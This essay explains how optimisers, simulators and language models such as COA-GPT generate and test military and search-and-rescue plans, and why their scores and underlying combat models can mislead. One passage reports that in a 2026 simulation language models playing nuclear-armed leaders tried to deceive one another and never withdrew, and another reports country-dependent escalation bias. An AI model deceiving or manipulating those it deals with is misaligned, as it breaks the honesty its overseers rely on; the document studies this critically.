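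Heuristic search looks for good plans without proving that they are the best. Many versions start with a complete plan and change it a little at a time. One of these, tabu search, can accept a change that makes the plan worse, and it keeps a list of recent moves to avoid going straight back. *A Reactive Tabu Search Metaheuristic Extension* (Tekelioglu, 2001) applied it to tanker aircraft. In a student project with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Marrone ran a simple tanker scheduler many times with the requests in random order, then used an optimiser to merge the resulting schedules. Over 200 scenarios, the merged schedules needed 5.0 per cent fewer tankers than the simple scheduler, but this comparison doesn't show how many a perfect schedule would need.

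Even a proof of optimality covers only the plans that the model can express, scored by its objective function with the inputs it received. The split of 27 trucks over the bridge and 13 through the hills was optimal for a bridge that could take a truck every six minutes. The way a tool divides the problem also affects the quality of the plan. Traditional tools for aerial refuelling first schedule the aircraft that need fuel and then the tankers that supply it. Each schedule may be optimal by itself, but together they can waste fuel, for instance by sending an inefficient tanker on a long flight. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Aerial Refueling Optimization Engine* schedules both together to avoid this.

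### A missing person and three search teams

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces the theory behind allocation methods in search and rescue to the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, and calls it the backbone of SAROPS, the US Coast Guard's search planning system.

A person is missing in one of two sectors. The planner puts the chance of sector 1 at 0.6 and sector 2 at 0.4. A team that searches the right sector finds the person with probability 0.3 in sector 1, which is wooded, and 0.5 in sector 2, which is open. Three teams are available. If *a* teams search sector 1 and *b* search sector 2, the chance of success is

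*S* = 0.6(1 − 0.7^*a*) + 0.4(1 − 0.5^*b*), with *a* + *b* = 3

The planner can solve this greedily, assigning each team in turn to the sector where it adds most to the chance of success. The first team would add 18 percentage points in sector 1 (0.6 × 0.3) or 20 in sector 2 (0.4 × 0.5), so it goes to sector 2. A second team there would add only 10 points, because it helps only if the first one missed, so it goes to sector 1 and adds 18. The last team would add 12.6 points in sector 1 or 10 in sector 2, so it also goes to sector 1. The plan is two teams in sector 1 and one in sector 2, with a 50.6 per cent chance of success.

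Greedy search gives the best plan here, unlike in the helicopter example, because every team uses the same amount of the budget and each extra team in a sector adds less than the one before. Hong gives the continuous version, in which each bit of effort goes wherever it currently adds the most.

The table shows the chance of success for all four plans, first with the planner's inputs and then with one of them corrected.

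| Teams in sectors 1 and 2 | Planner's inputs | Detection in sector 2 really 0.2 | Location odds really 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 39.4% | 39.4% | 19.7% |
| 2 and 1 | 50.6% | 38.6% | 50.3% |
| 1 and 2 | 48.0% | 32.4% | 61.5% |
| 0 and 3 | 35.0% | 19.5% | 61.3% |

If fog cuts the detection rate in sector 2 to 0.2, the plan's chance of success is 38.6 per cent, well below the forecast of 50.6 per cent. The plan is still close to the best available, which would reach only 39.4 per cent. If the location odds are wrong instead, the plan succeeds 50.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly as forecast, but it is a poor choice because moving one team would have raised that to 61.5 per cent.

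The second error is hard to notice because the plan would find the person 51 per cent of the time if they were in sector 1 and 50 per cent of the time if they were in sector 2. The overall chance of success is therefore between 50 and 51 per cent, whatever the odds that the person is in each sector. A coastguard that compared its forecasts with its results over hundreds of similar searches would find that they closely matched and might conclude that its planning was sound.

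Errors about detection can make the chosen plan worse than an alternative. If the woods are so thick that a team's rate in sector 1 is 0.05, the chosen plan succeeds about 26 per cent of the time, while sending everyone to sector 2 would give 35 per cent. The formula also assumes that two teams in the same sector miss independently. If the second team would see only what the first saw, the chosen plan's chance falls to 38 per cent. The planner could find out which of these errors could alter the choice by changing the inputs one at a time, which analysts call sensitivity analysis.

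Hong distinguishes the planner's estimate of the probability of success from the true probability, which depends only on the effort spent where the person actually is. The optimal plan maximises the planner's estimate, but Hong constructs cases in which another plan always has a higher true probability. He also argues that no method can maximise the true probability at every moment. That seems right, because such a method would have to send every team to the person's location, which the planner does not know. Under Hong's assumptions, the true probability approaches 100 per cent as the search goes on, but a person in cold water may die before the search succeeds.

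In real searches, teams must also travel, so the method in *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (2024) chooses which points to visit as well as how much effort to spend at each. *Multi-Agent Discrete Search with Limited Visibility* (2017) gives a fast exact method for one search problem with several agents. It also discusses a more complex algorithm that guarantees only about 63 per cent of the best achievable value. The missing person may also be walking. *Optimal Search for a Moving Target in Discrete Time and Space* (1980) handles this by planning one time interval at a time. For each interval, it works out where the person would be if the searches in all the other intervals had failed, then plans the search as if the person were standing still. It repeats this over the intervals to improve the plan. None of these methods covers a target who watches the searchers and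 reacts, as a smuggler might with a patrol.

### The optimiser's curse

In the search example, a wrong number made the forecast too high, though a different error could just as easily have made it too low. But when a tool compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score, that score tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

Let plan *i* have true value *μ*ᵢ, and let the tool's estimate be *V*ᵢ = *μ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where the error *ε*ᵢ averages zero. No single estimate is biased. The tool picks the plan with the highest *V*ᵢ, which we can call plan *c*. Its estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the plan that is truly best, since otherwise the tool would have picked that one. Taking averages,

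E[*V*_c] ≥ max *μ*ᵢ ≥ E[*μ*_c]

A plan can win because it is good or because the error in its score was favourable, and most winners benefit from both. On average, the winning plan's score is therefore at least as high as its true value, and it is higher whenever errors can change which plan wins.

The size of the overstatement depends on how many plans compete. If *n* plans are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation *σ*, the expected overstatement is *σ* times the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution:

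∫ *x* *n* *φ*(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

where *φ* is the normal density, Φ is its cumulative distribution and the integral runs over all values of *x*. This comes to about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Suppose a tool compares 100 search plans that would all succeed 40 per cent of the time, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The recommended plan will have an expected score of about 52.5 per cent.

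This calculation exaggerates the problem for many real tools, because plans share inputs and therefore errors. A wrong weather forecast may raise every score together, making all the scores misleading without changing which plan ranks first. If the correlation between the errors is 0.75, the overstatement due to selection is half as large as calculated.

The optimizer's curse also weakens when some plans are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their earlier simulation of a choice among three plans after a reader found a mistake in it. With a gap of one standard deviation between the plans' true values, the best plan is chosen 73 per cent of the time, and the chosen plan's value is overstated by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 first reported. With a gap of three, the best plan is chosen 98 per cent of the time and the overstatement almost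 disappears.

An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean a bad choice. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study experiments that compare treatments and derive an identity that fits the search example too:

(score − chosen plan's true value) − (score − best plan's true value) = regret

Regret is the value lost by not choosing the best plan. The wrong detection rate made the score 12 points too high but led to only 0.8 points of regret, while the wrong location odds made the score just 0.3 points too high but led to 11.2 points of regret. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that no correction was best for every purpose. Uncorrected estimates worked well for choosing the best option, even where they predicted its performance poorly.

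### Correcting the winning score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner believed before the analysis. Suppose plans of this type have true values that average *m* with standard deviation *τ*, and the tool's estimates have errors with standard deviation *σ*. With normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

revised value = *m* + *w*(*V* − *m*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

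Bayesian adjustment moves noisier estimates further towards the average. If the prior and the error model are right, picking the option with the largest revised value no longer causes a bias, because each revised value is already the planner's best guess given all the estimates, and knowing which is largest adds no information.

The correction can change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose *m* is 40 per cent and *τ* is 5 points. A plan in unfamiliar country scores 55 with an error of 10 points, and a plan on well-known ground scores 50 with an error of 2.5. The revised values are 43 and 48, so the plan on well-known ground now ranks first. If all the errors are the same size, every score moves the same fraction of the way towards *m* and the ranking doesn't change, but the commander gets a less optimistic forecast.

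The revised estimates depend on the prior, and commenters on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the paper, asked where the prior should come from. One objected that the revised numbers are still based on earlier estimates and may just hide old mistakes. This is a fair complaint. In the example of 100 equally good plans, a planner who assumed *τ* was 5 points would revise the winning 52.5 per cent to about 46, which is still six points too high.

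A hierarchical model reduces the difficulty by estimating *m* and *τ* from the scores. Smith and Winkler used one, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, cites a largely forgotten paper that did too. If 100 scores vary by about 5 points and the known error is also 5 points, the plans probably differ very little, and the model lowers the top plan's estimate to about 40 per cent. But the planner still has to know the size of the error. The model also treats the plans as members of one group, so it will lower the estimate for a plan that really is exceptional.

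Scores can also be inflated for reasons other than noise, and the corrections work less well in those cases. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities with limited places. They built the simulation so that no assignment could produce more employment than a random one. When they used the same predictive model to choose the assignments and then evaluate them, the estimated gains were around 60 per cent.

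A common safeguard is to choose the plan with a model trained on half the data and score it with a model trained on the other half. Bastani and colleagues show that this isn't enough if both models have the same systematic error. For example, statistical methods often pull predictions towards zero where data are thin, and an optimiser can exploit that in both halves. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on model-based evaluation.

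The more reliable test needs past decisions that were made at random. Analysts can look at the cases where the random choice matched what the tool would have recommended, and see what followed. Researchers behind one refugee-matching system have since used estimates that don't depend on a predictive model to establish its gains, so the algorithm may have worked well even if the original evidence for it was weak. Armed forces rarely assign missions at random, and when a planning tool displays the predicted success of its recommendation, that prediction usually comes from the same model that produced the recommendation.

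### Scheduling tanker aircraft

Aerial refuelling is easier to check because the Air Force can count flights and fuel afterwards. Each day its planners match tankers to the aircraft that need fuel, at the right place, height and time. Staff at the air operations centre in Qatar used to do this with magnets on a whiteboard, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it took five or six people more than eight hours a day. In 2017 the Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit introduced a planning program called Jigsaw.

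*The Air Force seeks to accelerate efficiency*, an article by Poland from the service's energy office, gives the fullest official figures. Planning time fell from 8 to 12 hours down to 4. Tanker use became 3.6 per cent more efficient, which removed 1.8 flights a day and saved 180,000 gallons of fuel a week. The 3.6 per cent gain and the 1.8 flights are consistent if the centre was planning about 50 tanker flights a day.

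Other figures vary widely. Breaking Defense quoted the commander in the region on an early saving of 350,000 pounds of fuel a week, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gave 400,000 to 500,000 pounds. At about 6.7 pounds to the gallon, that is 52,000 to 75,000 gallons, well under half of Poland's figure. Federal News Network later reported about 200,000 gallons. The savings may have grown as planners learned the program, but demand for tankers also changes during a war, and none of these reports describes a comparison that accounted for that.

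Kessel Run, the Air Force software unit that developed Jigsaw, claims that it has helped save more than $500 million in fuel costs. Saving that much would take almost 18 years at 180,000 gallons a week and $3 a gallon. The magazine's figures imply about $13 a gallon, perhaps because they include the cost of getting fuel to the tanker and into the air. At that price, it would take about four years. The total therefore depends heavily on which price per gallon is used.

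NATO Innovation Hub describes a more direct test from a refuelling course in February 2020. Four students took three hours to plan 108 refuelling requests, using 28 tanker flights. One person who knew nothing about refuelling planning used Jigsaw, after a half-hour introduction, to plan the same requests in an hour and a half with 25 flights. This is better evidence than the weekly totals because the task was the same, but the test covered only one person and one set of requests, and the comparison was with students rather than experienced planners.

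Poland attributes the measured savings to the program as launched in 2017, before the Air Force added automatic planning. Much of the gain must have come from putting the requests and tankers on one shared screen, where a person could see a wasteful flight and remove it. Poland forecast that automatic planning would improve efficiency by a further 10 per cent, or five fewer tankers in an average day's orders, with planning taking less than 30 minutes. Federal News Network reported hopes that it could increase the fuel savings as much as fivefold.

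Fuel is a good objective because everyone can measure it, but minimising it may also remove spare tankers that would be useful when one breaks down. Robust optimisation can keep such a reserve by seeking plans that work acceptably across a range of conditions. Minimising fuel also ignores the danger to tankers on the ground. Hoch and Yoon, in another student project with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, added the risk to tankers parked at bases within an opponent's reach. When the program had the threat data before it assigned tankers to bases, it cut ground risk by 100 per cent, but risk in the air rose by 7.4 per cent and 1 per cent of the refuelling requests were lost. When it received the data only after scheduling, it cut ground risk by 9.3 per cent. The 100 per cent reduction means that every tanker parked outside the threat circles on the program's map. An opponent with a longer-range missile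 than the planners expected could still hit them.

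## How plans are generated and tested in simulation and with language models

Planners can use a formula to score a split convoy or a search for a missing person, but no formula gives the result of a ground battle, where what one company can do at noon depends on what happened to another at ten. A program can instead use a simulator to search for good battle plans. It proposes some plans, simulates each one, scores the results, and uses the scores to decide which plans to try next. The search ends when the plans stop improving or the staff runs out of time.

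For the convoy, a program might start with a few hundred random timetables for the forty trucks. The simulator would move the trucks and fire the opponent's artillery according to its rules, and each timetable's score would be the number of trucks in the town by 06:00. The program would keep the best timetables, change some departure times and run the simulator again. If a programmer had simplified the simulation by making the artillery fire only on the hour, then after a few thousand trials the program would probably recommend a timetable that kept every truck away from the bridge on the hour. That timetable would look clever but depend entirely on the programmer's simplification.

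### FOX and its six enemy plans

FOX-GA, a genetic algorithm for ground combat, is an early example of a system that both generates and tests plans. In *FOX-GA* (1998), Hayes and Schlabach describe a version that handles one scenario, in which a mechanised brigade attacks an enemy battalion. Each plan is a string of 36 binary digits that encodes ten choices, such as the formation, each unit's share of resources and the use of the reserve. About 45 billion strings represent valid plans. FOX-GA could test 50 plans a second, so testing them all would have taken more than 28 years.

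The program starts with random plans and pairs them up. It cuts the digit strings for both plans in a pair at the same random point and swaps the ends to produce two new plans, occasionally flipping a digit. From the two parents and two children, it keeps the best plan and the best one with a different formation, so that the population doesn't fill up with copies of one plan.

FOX scores a plan by simulating it on a very simple map, where a few routes of attack cross a few lines of defensible ground. Units fight when they meet at a crossing, and the ratio of their strengths determines the losses. Each surviving unit then stays, advances, falls back or moves sideways according to a set of rules. The score depends on the strength left on each side and, if the commander wishes, on the ground gained or lost.

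FOX tests each plan in six simulated battles, one against each of six enemy plans that the developers wrote in advance. Enemy units can fall back or shift during a battle because they follow the movement rules too, but FOX never chooses the enemy's plan in response to the attacker's. It takes the plain average of the six results.

Hayes and Schlabach's claim that this average tends to favour robust plans is only partly true. Suppose one plan scores 80 against five of the enemy plans and 0 against the sixth, while another scores 65 against all six. The averages are about 67 and 65, so FOX would rank the first plan higher even though it could lose the brigade. The average also gives the six enemy plans equal weight, but an intelligence officer would rarely believe they are equally likely.

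The crude map makes FOX fast. A staff needs 10 to 15 minutes to wargame one plan against one enemy plan by hand, while FOX could evaluate 3,000 plans a minute. Hayes and Schlabach argue that a highly accurate simulation would probably have been counterproductive, because the program needed to look at many plans and a rough assessment was enough to find reasonable ones. FOX shows the best 10 or 20 to officers, who use their own judgment to pick three to five for detailed work. This approach works well if the officers know what the wargame leaves out, but less well if they are tired and take the top plan.

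Hayes and Schlabach also compared FOX with two other search methods. Random search found far worse plans. A method that improved random plans step by step found plans in 45 different formations, against 23 for FOX, but FOX's plans were better within any given formation. FOX's wargame scored the plans from all three methods, so the comparison can't show which plans would win a battle.

### Seven platoons against sixteen

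In a Swedish study, *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025) use much the same loop on a real map. They ask where a mechanised force should place its platoons to stop an enemy battalion of 16 platoons from advancing west across Rådmansö, near Norrtälje. They mark 14 areas, which they call boxes, where fighting could take place. There are about two billion billion ways to assign 16 defending platoons to these boxes.

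The program starts with 256 arrangements spread across the possibilities. It then either moves one platoon in a promising arrangement, most often to a nearby box, or combines two arrangements. It simulates each new arrangement, adds it to the pool, and drops the worst one. For ten platoons, the program needs to simulate only about 4,500 arrangements, which takes seven or eight minutes on twelve processor cores.

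The simulation calculates each side's losses inside a box using tables from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth, based on the ratio of the two sides' strengths and the type of attack and defence. A unit that falls to 30 per cent of its original combat value is out of the battle. The simulation ignores terrain and weather.

The program looks for the arrangement with the lowest value of

*X* = *R* + 0.2 × (blue losses) − 0.1 × (red losses)

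Blue is the defender, and *R* is the combat value of the red force that breaks through. Since red losses are red's initial combat value minus *R*, the formula amounts to minimising 1.1*R* − 0.2*B*, where *B* is the blue strength that survives. The program would therefore sacrifice up to five and a half blue platoons to stop one red platoon of the same combat value. That might be right for the last defence of a port, but it would make no sense for a force ordered to delay the enemy and survive. Schubert and colleagues say that stopping red comes first, but they give no derivation for the two weights that set this ratio.

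In the simulation, seven blue platoons are enough to stop the 16 red ones. The best arrangement puts one infantry platoon forward to delay the enemy and five together further back for the main battle. But when Schubert and colleagues grouped similar seven-platoon arrangements into 51 clusters, only two clusters contained any that won.

The model of the opponent makes even those wins hard to trust. The red routes and timings come from a recorded 2003 demonstration of intelligence sensors, in which no combat took place. However the fighting goes, each red platoon follows its recorded route until it is destroyed. After each blue victory, by contrast, the program tries up to 40 new arrangements for every surviving blue platoon and continues with the best. The result is therefore that seven platoons can stop sixteen if the sixteen keep to a timetable that the defender's planning program already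 has. Schubert and colleagues want to help a force outmanoeuvre an equal or stronger opponent, but this test doesn't show whether their method works against one that changes its route in response.

### COA-GPT

FOX and the Swedish program both need a specialist to turn the mission into numbers, whereas COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory's experimental system, accepts much of it in words. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe how the system works and their first tests of it. They used two OpenAI models that are now several generations old, GPT-4 Turbo and a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

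The system first gives the model standing instructions to act as a commander's assistant and give every friendly unit exactly one command. Each command tells the unit either to move to a point and attack anything on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit. The instructions also include only five sentences of military doctrine. These list the forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the basic offensive and defensive tasks. They don't explain when a flank attack is better than a frontal one, so the model must rely on its training for that.

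The friendly force's mission is to cross a river from west to east, destroy all the enemy units and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. A short description of the terrain gives the coordinates of four bridges. A data file lists every unit on both sides with its type and exact position, so the model has the location of every enemy unit before it starts planning. In some trials, the model also receives a satellite image with the units drawn on it.

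The model returns the plan in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. A plan has a name, an overview and a list of commands. The overview must explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the alternatives. Staff can enter planning assumptions into COA-GPT, but the output format has no field for the assumptions behind the finished plan.

COA-GPT then draws the plan on a map, and a person can ask for changes in ordinary language. In the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two requests every time. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. The second was to send only the scout to the northern bridge and split the other ground units into two groups that would advance on the enemy's two artillery units. These requests give the model most of a plan, including the tactical idea, so if the score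 rises after them, that shows only that the model can turn instructions into correct commands.

### The StarCraft II test

The battle took place in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game whose units the researchers had adjusted to resemble real ones, with siege tanks, for example, standing in for Abrams tanks. The friendly side had 16 units and the enemy had 17. The game's software sent the defenders to fixed positions at the three main crossings, where they fired on anything that came within range. One enemy aviation unit patrolled a fixed route. Each friendly unit carried out its single command until the battle ended.

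A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for each retreat across a bridge. A friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and was then destroyed therefore left the score unchanged. Goecks and Waytowich list no points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

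The COA-GPT paper compared its system with two kinds of learned policy, each in one version that used images and one that used lists of unit positions. One kind used ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The other learned from increasingly difficult exercises built around one human demonstration and needed 112,000 simulated battles. The scores for these policies came from earlier published work. A human expert also played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

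The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. The text-only version beat all the learned policies on average, even without human feedback. The version with images performed about as well as those policies before feedback and better after it. The best version's mean score was 3.4 per cent below the human expert's.

However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, and the human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses were higher because it gave one order at the start, while the others could give new orders throughout. That seems likely, and it makes the model's total score more impressive. It also means that the test compared two different tasks, planning once and commanding continuously.

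The 50 runs for each version also provide less evidence than 50 independent runs would. They consist of five plans run ten times each, and because StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, rerunning a plan mostly repeats the same battle. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the spread in the results to differences between the plans. The effective sample size is therefore closer to five than to 50, and all five plans are for one mission on one map.

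In the test, a general-purpose language model produced complete, executable plans within seconds, with no training on the scenario, and the plans worked against this enemy. But the enemy had no reserve to send to a threatened bridge, could not hide, and never blew up a bridge. Goecks and Waytowich call this opponent model simplistic and want to replace it with one that has intentions and strategies. Scores against a passive enemy are a poor guide to scores against an active one, and even strong learned policies have lost to opponents trained to beat them. A newer language model would presumably score higher on the same map, but it would still be tested against defenders who stay at the same three crossings.

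### How a language model fills gaps in a brief

An optimiser with no travel time for a road stops and reports an error, but a language model keeps writing. It produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each according to what is likely to follow the text so far. If the brief leaves out a fact that the plan needs, the model usually fills the gap with something typical of the plans and manuals it was trained on. The finished text does not show which facts came from the brief and which the model added.

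Suppose a brigade asks a language model to plan how to move forty trucks to a town by 06:00, using either the bridge road or the hill road. The model might write that the first trucks leave at midnight and cross the bridge at two-minute intervals while engineers stand by there. The midnight departure depends on loading finishing on time. The two-minute interval requires a strong bridge, but the brigade did not mention the bridge's strength. Keeping the engineers at the bridge assumes that nobody will need them in the hills. An officer could object to any of these assumptions, but the plan presents them as decisions.

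The instructions for COA-GPT encourage the model to fill gaps in this way. They require a command for every unit, even if the model has too little information about it. They also require an explanation of why the plan is feasible, but Goecks and Waytowich describe no calculation of time, fuel or ammunition that the explanation would have to match. This did little harm in StarCraft II because the game determined which units could cross a bridge, but a real brigade would discover that a crossing was infeasible only when it reached the river.

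Asking the model for the plan several times can reveal these assumptions. COA-GPT generated five plans for each version from the same mission, and their results differed enough to account for most of the variation in the scores. Since the mission had not changed, those differences must have come from the model. Human feedback raised the average score and reduced the variation, probably because it settled choices that the original mission text had left open.

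Rewording the brief is a stricter check. Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth tested this in a 2024 study of military crisis simulations, in which five language models answered in their own words. Each model's answers differed in substance. Even with random sampling turned off, rewording that kept the meaning changed the recommendations. For most of the models, rewording could change the answers more than random sampling did. Newer models may be more consistent than these, which date from 2024, but the test is easy enough for any staff to repeat.

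Consistency alone is not enough. A model that always overestimates the bridge will produce the same bad timetable however the staff phrases the question.

Some assumptions depend on which country the model is told it is advising. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 expert-written foreign policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation significantly more often than others, but all showed some bias by country, often recommending less escalatory action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A planner who entered a country's name would have no reason to expect it to affect how cautious the recommendation was.

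In a simulation published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. The models tried to deceive one another and reasoned about what their opponents believed. None chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Park and colleagues take simulations of this kind as evidence that current models can reason strategically in complex conflicts. They may be right, but a model can reason at length about an opponent and still recommend a bad plan, and nobody knows how the imaginary crises would really have ended. The simulations also deal with the decisions of national leaders rather than the practical matters a brigade planner needs to know about, such as roads and fuel.

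### Whether the simulators resemble war

A simulator's score is only as reliable as its model of combat. Validation means checking whether a model represents the real world well enough for its intended use, and people inside and outside the American defence establishment have complained for decades that combat models receive too little validation.

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed more than 900 technical reports and articles for *Models, Data, And War* (1980), which described the scientific understanding of conventional combat as relatively primitive. The report borrowed the term "squishy" for problems that have no well-defined mathematical form, such as deciding what forces NATO needs to defend itself. Two analysts with the same knowledge can write plausible, mathematically correct models of a squishy problem and reach very different conclusions, and no one can prove either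 of them wrong. GAO wanted every study to state its assumptions and limitations. The Department of Defense replied that its existing arrangements were satisfactory.

In *The Base of Sand Problem*, a criticism from within the profession that modellers still cite, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) presented their conclusions from a workshop of experienced model builders. They argued that the Pentagon was fascinated by faster computers and better displays but took far too little interest in whether the models were right. Little money went into collecting data on real combat. Organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one but faster, or because it agreed with the impressions of the most senior officer concerned.

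Davis and Blumenthal's examples show how flaws in a model can give officers false beliefs. Some large war games underestimated the effects of surprise and rapid manoeuvre, so officers came to believe that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers. Others used average terrain for each cell of the map, and officers wrongly concluded that certain regions were impassable. When policymakers asked in 1989 for the smallest force that could hold NATO's front, the estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions. According to Davis and Blumenthal, more detail did not necessarily help, because a more detailed model has more numbers that nobody has measured. Some detailed models predicted losses far above anything in history.

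Davis and Blumenthal note that the raw ratio of forces has historically had no relationship to who won. A relationship appears only after an analyst adjusts each side's strength for terrain, preparation, training and organisation. The values of some of these factors may not be known until after the battle, so models that depend on them are sometimes better at describing a past battle than at predicting the next one. The point about force ratios bears directly on FOX and the Swedish study, which both calculate losses from the ratio of the two sides' strengths. Schubert and colleagues adjust for the type of attack and defence, but not for terrain.

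The best-known equations of combat have also done badly against the record. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed in 1914 that when everyone on each side can fire at everyone on the other, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

d*B*/d*t* = −*rR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

Here *B* and *R* are the numbers on each side, and *b* and *r* are how effectively each side shoots. The equations are called the "square law" because they keep *bB*² − *rR*² constant during the fight. If 30 tanks fight 10 equally good ones to the finish, about 28 of the 30 survive. Under an alternative linear law, in which *bB* − *rR* stays constant, only 20 survive. Using a program to rank plans by losses therefore requires knowing which law, if either, applies.

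The Dupuy Institute, which continues Trevor Dupuy's work and has its own combat model, lists nine tests of Lanchester's equations against historical ground combat, including the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. The tests did not establish the square law, and could not really establish the linear law either. The institute or its predecessors supplied the data for all nine, but other researchers ran eight of them independently. The institute overstates the evidence when it claims that no test has ever supported the equations for ground combat, since GAO says a study of Iwo Jima verified them. However, that study had daily losses for only the American side, which makes it much easier to find a curve that fits.

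According to the Dupuy Institute, analysts validated Dupuy's later model by collecting data on battles from the First World War, the Second World War and the period since. They ran the model twice on each battle, first assuming that both sides fought equally well and then using the combat effectiveness value that the first run indicated. Only the first run is a fair test of prediction, because the second uses a value that depends on the battle's outcome.

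### Forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War

Before American forces drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in February 1991, officials and outside analysts forecast how many Americans would be killed or wounded. The table lists the main forecasts that the Dupuy Institute collected, followed by the generally accepted American figures for the war.

| Forecast | Date | Killed and wounded | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
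| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, according to the press | September 1990 | 20,000–30,000 | not stated |
| Central Command medical staff | December 1990 | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Army Personnel Command | February 1991 | 20,000 in five days | not stated |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | November 1990 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the lower case |
| Joshua Epstein, military analyst | December 1990 | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
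| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | January 1991 | not stated | fewer than 1,000 |
| **Actual** | | **about 615** | **148** |

Central Command's forecast of deaths was 47 times too high. Epstein used a mathematical model, and even his lowest figure was seven times too high. Mearsheimer compared the quality of the two armies without a quantitative model, and the press praised him for his accuracy. He deserved some of the praise, but his forecast of "fewer than 1,000" was easier to get right than a range with a lower limit.

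The equations caused only part of the error. The earliest official forecasts probably assumed a frontal attack on Kuwait by one Army corps and a force of Marines, but General Norman Schwarzkopf's plan sent two Army corps around the Iraqi flank. Nobody on the list foresaw such a long air campaign before the ground attack. Medical staff also have good reason to forecast high, because a shortage of hospital beds does much more harm than a surplus. The evidence that the September figures came from a Pentagon wargame is circumstantial.

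Even after the plan had changed, Central Command's medical staff still expected 20,000 casualties, and Personnel Command expected the same number a few days before the ground attack. Every forecast that gave a lower limit was too high. If chance alone were responsible, some should have been too low. One very one-sided war isn't enough to show whether combat models are generally biased, but the result fits Davis and Blumenthal's complaint about exaggerated losses, which they finished writing before the ground war began.

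The problem persisted after the Cold War. According to the Dupuy Institute, RAND used a paper map and counters to wargame a possible Russian invasion of the Baltic states in 2016. RAND explained that existing models were ill-suited to a campaign in which small forces manoeuvre across open country. Its own computer model moved armies along links between fixed places, which works better for a continuous front. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) cites a 1975 call by John Stockfish of RAND to move talent from building models to studying combat. The criticism is still disputed. The Dupuy Institute acknowledges that three analysts wrote a December 2018 article in *Phalanx*, a military operations research journal, partly to rebut its post.

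### The rules, and the uses of a bad model

The Pentagon's Instruction 5000.61, reissued in 2024, sets rules for three checks on simulations. Verification tests whether the software does what its designers specified. Validation assesses how accurately the model and its data represent the real world for the intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a particular purpose, so a simulator accredited for training tank crews is not automatically accredited for ranking courses of action.

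A tool that ranks plans is hard to validate for its intended use, because analysts would need to know how the rejected plans would have turned out, and in a war they can observe only the result of the plan the commander chose. Software that passes verification can still be badly wrong. For example, FOX could apply its movement rules without error even if no real enemy would follow them.

The rules also don't guarantee that a commander learns how far to trust a result. An earlier GAO report, *DOD Simulations*, recommended that the Secretary of Defense explore requiring a statement about validation with every simulation's results. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented. Davis and Blumenthal were wary of central control because they thought that the office sponsoring a study must judge whether a model suits it, and that a central authority would produce "bureaucratic mischief".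 They also doubted the word "validation", because it suggests a precision that combat models can't have.

Their alternative was to use models to explore possibilities rather than to provide answers. Two decades later, Davis (2010) still argued in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* that modellers should take uncertainty seriously from the outset. *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* makes the related argument that a bad model can still have logically sound uses, provided the analyst is clear about what they are. It defines a bad model as one that contradicts some of the data or is grossly implausible in some respect.

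A simulator can help the staff test plans even if its casualty figures are inaccurate. Suppose the brigade's simulator makes the opponent's artillery slower and less accurate than it really is. If a plan still loses half the convoy in the simulation, the staff has a good reason to reject it, since the real artillery would probably do more damage. The simulator might also show that two groups of trucks would reach the same narrow junction at once, which nobody had noticed.

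A loop that searches for the highest score uses the simulator in the opposite way, discarding the plans that fail and keeping the one that does best. Its recommendation therefore depends on the simulator predicting success correctly. If the simulator models artillery as slow and inaccurate, the highest-scoring plan may be the one that leaves the most trucks waiting at the bridge, where faster, more accurate fire could hit them.

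## How assumptions drop out of sight in a recommendation

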